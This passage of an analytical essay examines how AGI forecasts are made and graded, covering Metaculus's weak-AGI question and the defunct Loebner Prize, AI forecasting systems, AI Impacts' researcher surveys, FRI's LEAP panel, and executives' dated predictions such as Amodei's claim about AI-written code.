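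The Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, is further from being settled. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted it as the only milestone left in February 2026. A hundred hours of play is about 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, and the programs that had explored the whole game by then had trained on many times as many. Newer models can probably learn faster. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without written instructions. However, *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time, while those games wait for the player to move.

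Mollick's tally counts the Turing test as passed, and some evidence supports that. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The researchers had told the model to play a persona. Whether this result meets the criterion depends on how much harder the Loebner contest was than a five-minute chat.

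### A prize that nobody awards

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, describes the format of the finals, which had four judges, four programs, four people and four rounds. In each round, each judge questioned one program and one person by instant message for 25 minutes. To win the silver medal, a program had to fool half the judges. In 2018 a chatbot called Mitsuku won the bronze medal, awarded to the best entrant, although its transcripts show that it fell far short of the silver standard. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it.

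The post rates this criterion as the hardest of the four because a judge who knows what to look for can keep testing a program's weak points. A program can also reveal that it isn't human by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, the creator of Mitsuku, remarked that a program that gives the exact population of Norway does not seem very human. A program also seems less than human if it refuses, in the manner of a commercial chatbot, to explain how to make a chemical weapon. A company would have to train a model specially to avoid such mistakes.

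Even a program that nobody could tell from a person would sometimes fail to win silver. If each of the four judges has to guess, the chance that at least two guess wrong is 11/16, or about 69%. The criterion does not define "reliably", but if it means winning silver three times in a row, such a program has only about a one-in-three chance (0.69³).

In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber examined the first contest and concluded that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Tying a question to an existing contest seemed to make the question more precise, but the question took on the contest's faults, and then the contest ended.

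Metaculus had already run into this problem with a smaller question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). It opened the question in September 2021, two years after the contest had ended. Only five people forecast, and their median was July 2031. Staff resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so nobody received a score. The decision is dated 27 October 2021 on one copy of the page and March 2025 on another.

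A much more popular question, Metaculus's *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters and a median forecast of 60%. As of December 2024, it was closed to forecasts, but staff had not yet resolved it.

### What the median date measures

The question's median date has moved often, as saved copies of the page show.

| Date of copy | Median date for weakly general AI | Months away |
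|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the expected wait hardly changed, so the median moved later by roughly a month each month. AI was improving quickly, and in early 2026 most prominent forecasters were moving their AGI dates earlier. The community may have thought that AI was disappointing or noticed that nobody was preparing the test.

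A second Metaculus question helps to tell these explanations apart. It asks when the first "general" AI will arrive, and its criteria are harder, including a complex manual task and a Turing test that does not depend on the Loebner Prize. Anthony's page listed its median as June 2033 in October 2025, February 2033 in June 2026, and October 2032 in July. The date for general AI thus moved about eight months earlier while the date for the weaker system moved ten months later. If only news about AI had driven these changes, both dates should have moved in the same direction. This suggests that doubts about the test, or about how staff would rule, caused much of the delay in the weaker system's date. It is not proof, because the two questions attract different forecasters and many people do not update old forecasts.

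The latest change seems to have a different cause. Between July and late October 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier and the median for general AI about two years earlier, to November 2030. In September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had announced that "AGI has arrived." Nobody had revived the Loebner Prize, so forecasters were probably reacting to stronger AI, or at least to the excitement about it.

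In the October copy, Metaculus put the lower quartile at 23 September 2026, a month before the copy's date. The community was thus giving a 25% chance that the system already existed. This is coherent because, under the question's older wording, the answer is the date when the successful system and its capabilities were first publicly described, even if the judgement comes later. A test in 2028 could show that a model released in 2026 met the criteria. Some of that 25% may also come from forecasts that nobody has updated.

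The same rule makes it hard to call an old forecast wrong. When a trader on the betting site Manifold opened *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a resolution, but a later ruling about an older model could still prove the forecast right. Metaculus lists the question's closing date as 1 January 2200, so no one has to decide before then.

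### A forecast with two parts

A probability on this question combines a belief about AI with a belief about testing. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a capable enough system will exist by the end of 2027. If it does, she thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will test it properly or that its developers will credibly vouch for it. Her forecast that the question will resolve by then should be 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.

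A forecaster who thinks AI has a 90% chance of being capable enough to pass, and a 40% chance of being tested if it is, will forecast 36%. A newspaper reader will probably take that number as her view of AI's abilities. Another forecaster might reach 36% from a 45% chance of capability and an 80% chance of testing, and readers couldn't see their disagreement in the published number. If the first forecaster learns that a planned contest has lost its funding and cuts her estimate for testing to 20%, her forecast falls to 18%, though her view of AI hasn't changed.

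The scoring rule works as intended here. If she reports 90% while believing 36%, her expected Brier score is (0.9 − 0.36)² + 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.52, compared with 0.23 if she reports 36%. A proper rule rewards her for reporting what she believes about how the question will resolve, which may differ from what she believes about AI.

The question could also resolve as "Ambiguous", in which case nobody is scored. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 36% chance of a yes, a 34% chance of a no and a 30% chance that staff will rule the question ambiguous. Only the first two outcomes affect her score, so her best report is 0.36/0.70, or 51%. That is 15 points higher than the probability she actually gives to a yes.

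### The letter and the spirit

Metaculus staff could settle the question by considering what its author was trying to find out. The older wording describes the four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. If an AI can do research-level mathematics, it seems pedantic to withhold a yes because nobody has tested it on an Atari game. On this view, staff should accept a close substitute for each missing test.

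Members who read the criteria carefully could reasonably object to a lenient ruling, which would penalise them if they chose a late date because they expected nobody to run the test. People also disagree about the spirit of the question. Some members seem to forecast when the four criteria will be met, while others forecast when their own idea of AGI will arrive, so the median may blend answers to two questions.

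Metaculus normally resolves a question by the literal wording of its resolution criteria, and the background text is there to inform forecasters. Staff use "Ambiguous" when it is unclear what happened, for instance because an expected source of information has stopped reporting, and "Annulled" when a question's assumptions no longer hold. They can clarify an open question, but they consider whether doing so would be unfair to people who have already forecast.

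The question need not be annulled just because the Loebner Prize no longer exists, since the criterion asks for a test "of the type" that would win it. Metaculus staff interpret this as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because transcripts show that judges in the old contest asked the programs Winograd-style questions. The San Diego experiment would probably not count, but a long test with expert judges would, whoever ran it.

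Developers could also settle the question themselves, because the older wording accepts their confident and credible statement that a system meets the criteria. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to making one in September 2026 when he said of AGI, "I do think we're there," but AGI Society points out that neither he nor Huang named a definition or a test. In its comparison of Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, the only evidence for Turing's imitation game comes from earlier GPT models. Companies have little reason to spend money on making a model pass for an ordinary person if they can announce AGI in an interview.

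Under the older wording, the question's author and two AI experts would settle any remaining dispute by majority vote. That is more independent than letting forecasters grade themselves, but the author would choose both experts.

The Manifold market had a looser rule and would resolve yes if industry experts agreed in hindsight that weak AGI had arrived by the end of 2025. One trader refused to bet, saying industry experts are biased. Loose criteria give power to whoever interprets them, though precise criteria can become impossible to test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that Metaculus and the prediction markets are always playing games with resolution criteria. Trickery isn't needed to explain the problem with the Metaculus question, because its author chose a contest that still existed, at least on paper, and later disappeared.

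The uncertainty also affects other questions, such as how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Metaculus reports a median forecast of 28.1 months from 357 people, but that period has no agreed starting point until somebody settles the weak AGI question.

### What the track record covers

Metaculus publishes its results, including how often events happened at each probability the community gave. Its overall record is good. Outsiders have calculated two site-wide Brier scores for it, and both are far better than a coin toss would produce.

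But the record can include only questions that staff have settled, and these are mostly about events a few months or years ahead. The question on weakly general AI has contributed nothing to it in almost seven years. The record also leaves out questions that staff resolve as ambiguous, so it measures accuracy only on questions that could be settled. The list that includes the forecast of Italy's gas storage also includes a forecast by 168 members of a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, but the record supports only the first kind of forecast.

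Forecasting skill may not carry over between subjects either. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated that progress the most, along with the general public. In the XPT's first results on AI, superforecasters were also less accurate than the experts.

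### AI systems as forecasters

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Entrants forecast events due by September, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions.

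These systems are usually ordinary language models with extra software around them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the software as a scaffold that leads the model through a long research process and tells it when to start copies of itself, called subagents, to investigate parts of the question. The startup Mantic also gives its system paywalled data. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that an agent from another startup, Preseen, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Metaculus Cup question and watched Vatican newsletters for another. Its author works with Preseen and so has an interest in its success, but he notes that parity means only that the difference between AI and the best people was not statistically significant, and he compares the Cup to an exhibition match.

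Suppose that one in ten Cup entrants was an AI system and that these systems were no better than the other entrants. The chance that they would take at least three of the top five places is less than 1%, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the result. The result is good evidence that the leading systems are better than most people who enter. It is weaker evidence that they are better than the best people, because some of the best people may not have entered and the order of the top five in a single season depends partly on chance.

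Until recently, Metaculus's own comparisons favoured human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises four quarterly tournaments and a continuing leaderboard in which the site's professional forecasters and AI systems answered the same questions. The professionals won every quarter by a large margin and were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. Many claims that AI had caught up rested on backtesting, in which a developer asks a system to forecast a past event using only information available before it happened. Tests on live questions had not reliably reproduced those results. The July and September results come from live questions, so this objection applies less to them, and the systems were also improving from month to month.

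Some developers point to their profits on prediction markets. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. That is hard to achieve by luck, but people hear about him because he won, and developers whose systems lost money are unlikely to mention it. His firm did not finish in the top five of the Cup in September. FutureSearch, another startup, reported a 6% gain on $100,000 since June. That is more typical of what a skilled trader might earn, but the record is too short to tell skill from luck.

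Alexander thinks parity is settled on ordinary questions but still open on other kinds. He also thinks general models such as ChatGPT are only about six months behind the specialised systems. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Choosing between policies depends on conditional forecasts. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but still thought top superforecasters were ahead.

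None of this is evidence that AI systems can forecast decades ahead, because the Cup's questions resolve within a season. The best evidence on how human forecasting skill fades with time is also short-range. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, which is impressive but covers less than a year. Backtesting can't easily fill the gap, because a model trained on recent text has been trained on accounts of how the past twenty years turned out. A fair test of fourteen-year forecasts would need a model trained on nothing written since 2012.

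Alexander tried such a question on FutureSearch's system, asking whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance, with a sensible account of the obstacles, including the hundreds of viruses that cause colds and the failure of fifty years of vaccine research. It also listed a measurement problem. The United States doesn't routinely count colds, and the pandemic distorted the years that would serve as a baseline, so even in 2040 people might not agree on whether the forecast was right.

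## Expert surveys that look decades ahead: AI Impacts and the LEAP panel

Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up. Newspapers that want specialists' views often turn to the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace ran for AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace notes that the paper on the first round was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017. In 2025 FRI, which had run the XPT, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same experts answer new questions every month.

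### A date that keeps moving closer

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks when HLMI will exist, assuming that science continues without serious disruption, then combines the answers into one forecast and reports the year in which the chance reaches 50%. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey (Grace 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*) and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

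The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the date had moved to 2042, so the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Respondents answered before AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so 2042 reflects opinion at the end of 2024.

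AI Impacts publishes a range of dates with a probability for each, unlike the organisers of the 1972 poll. In the 2023 survey, for example, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

The reason the date moved is harder to establish. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions matched those of the two earlier rounds, so a change of wording is an unlikely cause. But different people answered, with 738 respondents from two leading AI publication venues in 2022 and 2,778 from six in 2023. The wider sample could explain part of the twelve-year jump, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in the fourteen months between the surveys. Only comparing the answers of people who took both surveys could show how much of the jump came from people changing their minds.

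### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, and the answers are much later.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI), 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Both questions are about what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap. Grace and her colleagues also found it puzzling, and suggested that differences in how the questions were defined and formatted might explain part of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect people to build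 an AI that does everything better than they do and then leave it unused for generations. A likelier explanation is that "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers, while "task" makes them think of something a computer might do.

The gap also makes it hard to hold the survey's respondents to account. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. For all occupations becoming automatable, they gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which comes to about 15% by 2047 if the chance rises steadily between those years. If machines can do everything by 2047, the Brier score is 0.25 on the first question and about 0.72 on the second. If they can't, the scores are 0.25 and 0.02. Someone in 2047 could therefore make AI researchers look good or bad by choosing which question to cite. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, counts such framing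 effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

### Who replies

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, had already objected to the previous round's 15% response rate, arguing that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the invitation.

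When response rates are this low, a modest difference in willingness to reply can greatly distort the results. Suppose that 30% of 20,000 researchers expect HLMI within twenty years, and that 15% of this group replies but only 8% of the others do. The overall response rate is then about 10%, but this group makes up about 45% of the replies.

Grace and her colleagues looked for this problem in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That makes bias linked to the characteristics they could compare less likely, but within each group, people with stronger views about AI may still have been keener to reply. Another bias may work in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

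### What anyone can score so far

Most of the questions are about the distant future. In the latest round's most quoted result, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The question had no deadline, so the answer can never be marked wrong.

AI Impacts also asked about nearer events. Respondents to its 2023 survey estimated when AI would manage 39 different tasks, according to TIME's *Katja Grace*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2024 paper on that survey, reports forecasts of at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, write a song that people can't tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a large language model without help.

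These forecasts have a probability and a date, but the survey named nobody to judge whether they came true. Systems that can complete half of METR's twelve-hour programming tasks can probably build a payment site, though someone would have to decide whether it meets the standard the respondents had in mind. For the song, someone would have to run a listening test. A place in the charts, which the State of AI Report accepted as evidence for a similar prediction, doesn't show that listeners were fooled.

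If a neutral panel agreed today that all three had happened, a forecast of exactly 50% by 2028 would earn a Brier score of 0.25 on each, the same as a coin toss, and a higher forecast would score better. But three early successes would be little evidence of how accurate the other forecasts are, since nobody can count the misses before the deadline. The published summaries mostly compare each round's dates with the previous round's, which measures changes in opinion, not accuracy.

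The forecast for HLMI itself can first be checked at the end of 2027, the year by which the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving. If it hasn't arrived, they will score 0.01 and a sceptic who had said 1% will score 0.0001, a difference too small to show which forecast was better.

None of these scores could be assigned to individual respondents anyway, because they are anonymous and AI Impacts publishes their answers in combined form. Someone who said 2030 and someone who said 2150 both contributed to the 2042 date, and neither will have to explain their answer. Respondents can't earn a reputation for good answers, so readers of the next survey can't give more weight to people who did well in the last one. With nothing to gain or lose, respondents also have little reason to spend an hour on a question instead of a minute.

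### The same people, asked again

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of LEAP, which started in June 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI chose prominent experts whom policymakers were likely to consult. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The surveys are due to continue until 2028.

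Participants usually give three values, which they think the answer has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also write out their reasons. In the first three rounds the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

This design fixes several of the faults of the AI Impacts surveys. FRI knows who gave which forecast, so by 2028 it should be able to say which panellists were accurate and whether those panellists share a view of the more distant future. For some questions it also has a baseline. The median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while extending the existing trend would give 6.8%. If the true figure turns out to be 6%, the trend will have been more accurate than the median forecast.

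Asking the same people again also distinguishes changes of opinion from changes in who answered. In the first round, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (7), electricity is one of the century (8) and agriculture one of the millennium (9). It repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

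These are small changes for nine months in which AI improved quickly. Of the people who answered twice, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point. The people who left the panel may have changed their minds differently, and the difference between a technology of the century and one of the millennium is too vague for anyone to score. Still, unlike AI Impacts, FRI can report how many people changed their answers and in which direction.

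FRI publishes LEAP's results by group, as it did with the XPT, so the public can't tell which experts forecast well unless FRI later decides to name them. The panel includes well-known professors with reputations to protect, and some of them, like the specialists in Tetlock's early study, might not have joined if their individual forecasts were going to be published.

### Disagreement inside the panel

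The experts often disagreed. Their median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. If it happens, the first group will have Brier scores below 0.04 and the second will have scores above 0.49 (lower is better). If it doesn't, the first group will score above 0.65 and the second below 0.09. One question can't prove that either group has better judgement, but a few dozen could begin to show which does.

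The disagreement has little to do with profession. FRI made 408 comparisons between types of expert and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This weakens the idea that economists are more sceptical than industry staff. It also suggests that a shortage of industry researchers may not have distorted the AI Impacts results much, although only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked at one of five leading companies.

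Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the median leaves out both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Most of the first LEAP forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, but in April 2026 FRI asked panellists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any system would achieve on METR's tasks by the end of that year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

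On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days the record had risen by more than four fifths of what the experts expected in more than eight months. Since the question concerns the longest horizon of the year, later models can only raise the answer, though METR could revise its estimate. Ramez Naam's later article gives METR's figure for the same model as four hours, which would already be above all three medians. The question stays open until 31 December, so the full size of the forecasting error isn't known yet.

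A trend line would probably have done better. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days implies a doubling about every seven months. In the same month, the AI 2027 team estimated that horizons were doubling every four months, which would have given about 6.4 hours. Even the team's older estimate of five and a half months would have given 4.3 hours. But METR's record rises in jumps, when somebody releases a much better model, so a forecast made just before a jump looks worse than one made just after.

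The panel's longer forecast is odder. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two medians imply that progress would slow from one doubling every seven months to one every three years or so. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. Others may have picked a round date that felt neither too soon nor too late, a habit Muehlhauser suspected in older predictions of human-level AI.

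The forecasts for FrontierMath also look too cautious. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers by 2030, and only 23% gave a central estimate of 90% or more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on the harder Tier 4. Corrections to the problems complicate the comparison, but that model would very likely score at least 90% on the easier tiers.

Other forecasts had a bad starting point. Using an early version of an economics paper, FRI told panellists that generative AI assisted about 2% of American working hours. A later version implied 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the figure they had seen. Given the newer figure, a panellist who expected a ninefold increase would have said 37%, while one who expected a rise of 16 percentage points would have said about 20%. When someone scores the question, its error will count against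 the forecasters, as with the AI Digest question on revenue.

### A vote share is not a probability

In its first round FRI also tried to measure opinion about AI progress as a whole, using three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the slow scenario AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and empty a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer.

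Since nobody can measure which scenario is closest, FRI asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030. The average expert's answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance of the rapid scenario, not of the share of panellists who would choose it.

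Within days a critic objected that the slow scenario was ambitious and that panellists had no option below it. One of the researchers replied that they had asked which scenario *best matched* reality, so anybody who expected less progress could choose "slow". He added that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened, which shows how differently people read the same description. He agreed that the published summary should have included "best matching".

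The critic then raised a more serious objection: these numbers were not probabilities of the scenarios. One panellist might be certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote of 23%, but only the second thinks most of the panel might choose "rapid".

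The best answer would also depend on how FRI scored the forecasts. If it penalised the squared gap between the forecast and the actual vote, the second panellist should say 23%, but if it penalised the plain gap, she should say 0%, because that is the most likely result by far. So a panellist could answer zero even if she thought a transformation was fairly likely.

The researchers defended the question as a form of *intersubjective resolution*, in which people's later judgement settles a matter that has no objective measure. This defence has some merit, because the expected vote share is the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But most readers wouldn't interpret a 23% chance of rapid progress that way.

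By 2 December FRI had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It also corrected its online announcement. The dispute took about three weeks. As with Armstrong and Sotala's misread column, the analysts answered for the mistake, not the forecasters.

### Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists

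FRI used a vote again in 2026 for its question on AGI, but worded it better. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. Both answers concern a definite event, which avoids the confusion over vote shares.

The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks involved, with human performance fixed at its 2025 level. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post instead requires the system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

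The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a vote before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. The middle half of the distribution ran from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 median assumes that the vote will happen, so it is easy to misquote. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). This chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

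LEAP's date is surprisingly late next to the AI Impacts result. HLMI must do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, while LEAP's AGI may fail a tenth of office tasks and cost five times as much. AGI should therefore come first, but AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI the earlier date, 2042. The two surveys asked different experts, and LEAP's question also requires a majority to agree. The wording may matter as well, because LEAP's definition refers to occupations, and AI Impacts found that people give much later dates when asked about occupations.

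Settling a question by panel vote has a clear advantage over the method used for the Metaculus question on weakly general AI. The panel can reach a verdict even if a contest is discontinued, and panellists can use common sense if a condition in the definition turns out to be silly. A vote also depends less on one person's opinion than the XPT question that Nick Bostrom will settle.

The drawback is that the forecasters also judge the outcome, which RAND did not let its Delphi panellists do for forecasts such as a Moon base. Deliberate cheating is a minor worry, because with more than 300 voters nobody can change the result much by voting for a favourite date. Shared bias is a bigger worry. Experts who have said for years that AGI is far away may be slow to admit that it has come, and Tetlock's research found forecasters making excuses of this kind. If most of the panel leaned the same way,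 its forecast and its verdict would be off in the same direction, and the forecast would look accurate.

A panel can also vote wrongly in either direction. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 45% chance that AI will meet the definition by 2040. If it does, she thinks there is a 60% chance that most of the panel will say so. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 5% chance that most will still say it has, perhaps because a famous company has announced it. Her forecast of the vote should be 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 30%. As on Metaculus, this forecast combines a view of AI with a view of how people will judge it.

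An outside jury that had made no forecasts could keep the benefits of a vote and avoid the conflict of interest. Richard Albright's eight judges did this for Kahn and Wiener's list. If AGI takes as long as FRI's experts expect, FRI would have to recruit such a jury anyway, because its surveys are due to end in 2028 and the question runs to 2100. By 2050 many of the present panellists will have retired or died, and the question will have no judges unless somebody keeps the panel going.

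## AI executives' dated predictions and the ways they have been graded

AI company executives make predictions under their own names, often in interviews, but rarely give a probability or say what would prove them wrong. The experts on FRI's panel give written probabilities, but the public does not learn who gave which.

### Four predictions in their own words

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most disputed of these predictions on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript in the Council's *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all" of it.

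Dario Amodei expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and whether it was secure, and thought AI would make them more productive as long as it was bad at those tasks. So he was not predicting that 90% of programmers would soon be out of work. He gave a probability only for a larger claim, that AI would come to resemble a "country of genius remote workers". He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident of that, and later in the event conceded that he might be wrong and "high on my own supply".

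Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, gave a livestreamed interview on 8 April 2024 to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He was less precise when Tangen asked about AGI, which he took to mean AI smarter than the smartest human. HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) quotes him as saying "probably next year, within two years", which would give him until April 2026.

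Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" start work that year and "materially change" what companies produce. This prediction is the first entry in the *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) on Intelligibberish, an anonymous website that grades executives' claims.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has given several dates for AGI. The first row of the table comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review by the researcher Jessica Taylor, and the other rows come from *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide.

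| When he spoke | What he said | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "Probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or earlier |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Over the whole period, his dates moved later and then came back to roughly where they had started. Comparing only the last two interviews with the one from December 2025 shows just the move to earlier dates. The interviews may also have concerned different things. The 2025 estimate was for AI that could invent a theory such as relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, a harder test than most definitions of AGI. None of the dates has arrived and none came with a probability, so nobody can score them yet.

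### What "90% of the code" could mean

Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. About seven months after his prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the possible interpretations, drawing on his public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic staff.

| Meaning | AI's share in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Code that staff merged into Anthropic's shared codebases | About 50% |
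| The same, on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that staff ran once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |
| All professional software | Well short of 90% |

Redwood Research thinks the prediction naturally refers to merged code and concludes that it was probably false, even on the charitable assumption that it was only about Anthropic.

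Amodei did not concede this. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought his prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Newspapers reported the claim without this qualification, and Redwood Research blames Amodei for that more than it blames the journalists.

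Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) objects that the prediction quietly became one about Anthropic after the deadline had passed. Amodei's March sentence names no company. He introduced it with "what we are finding", so he may have meant his own staff, but the audience could not have known that.

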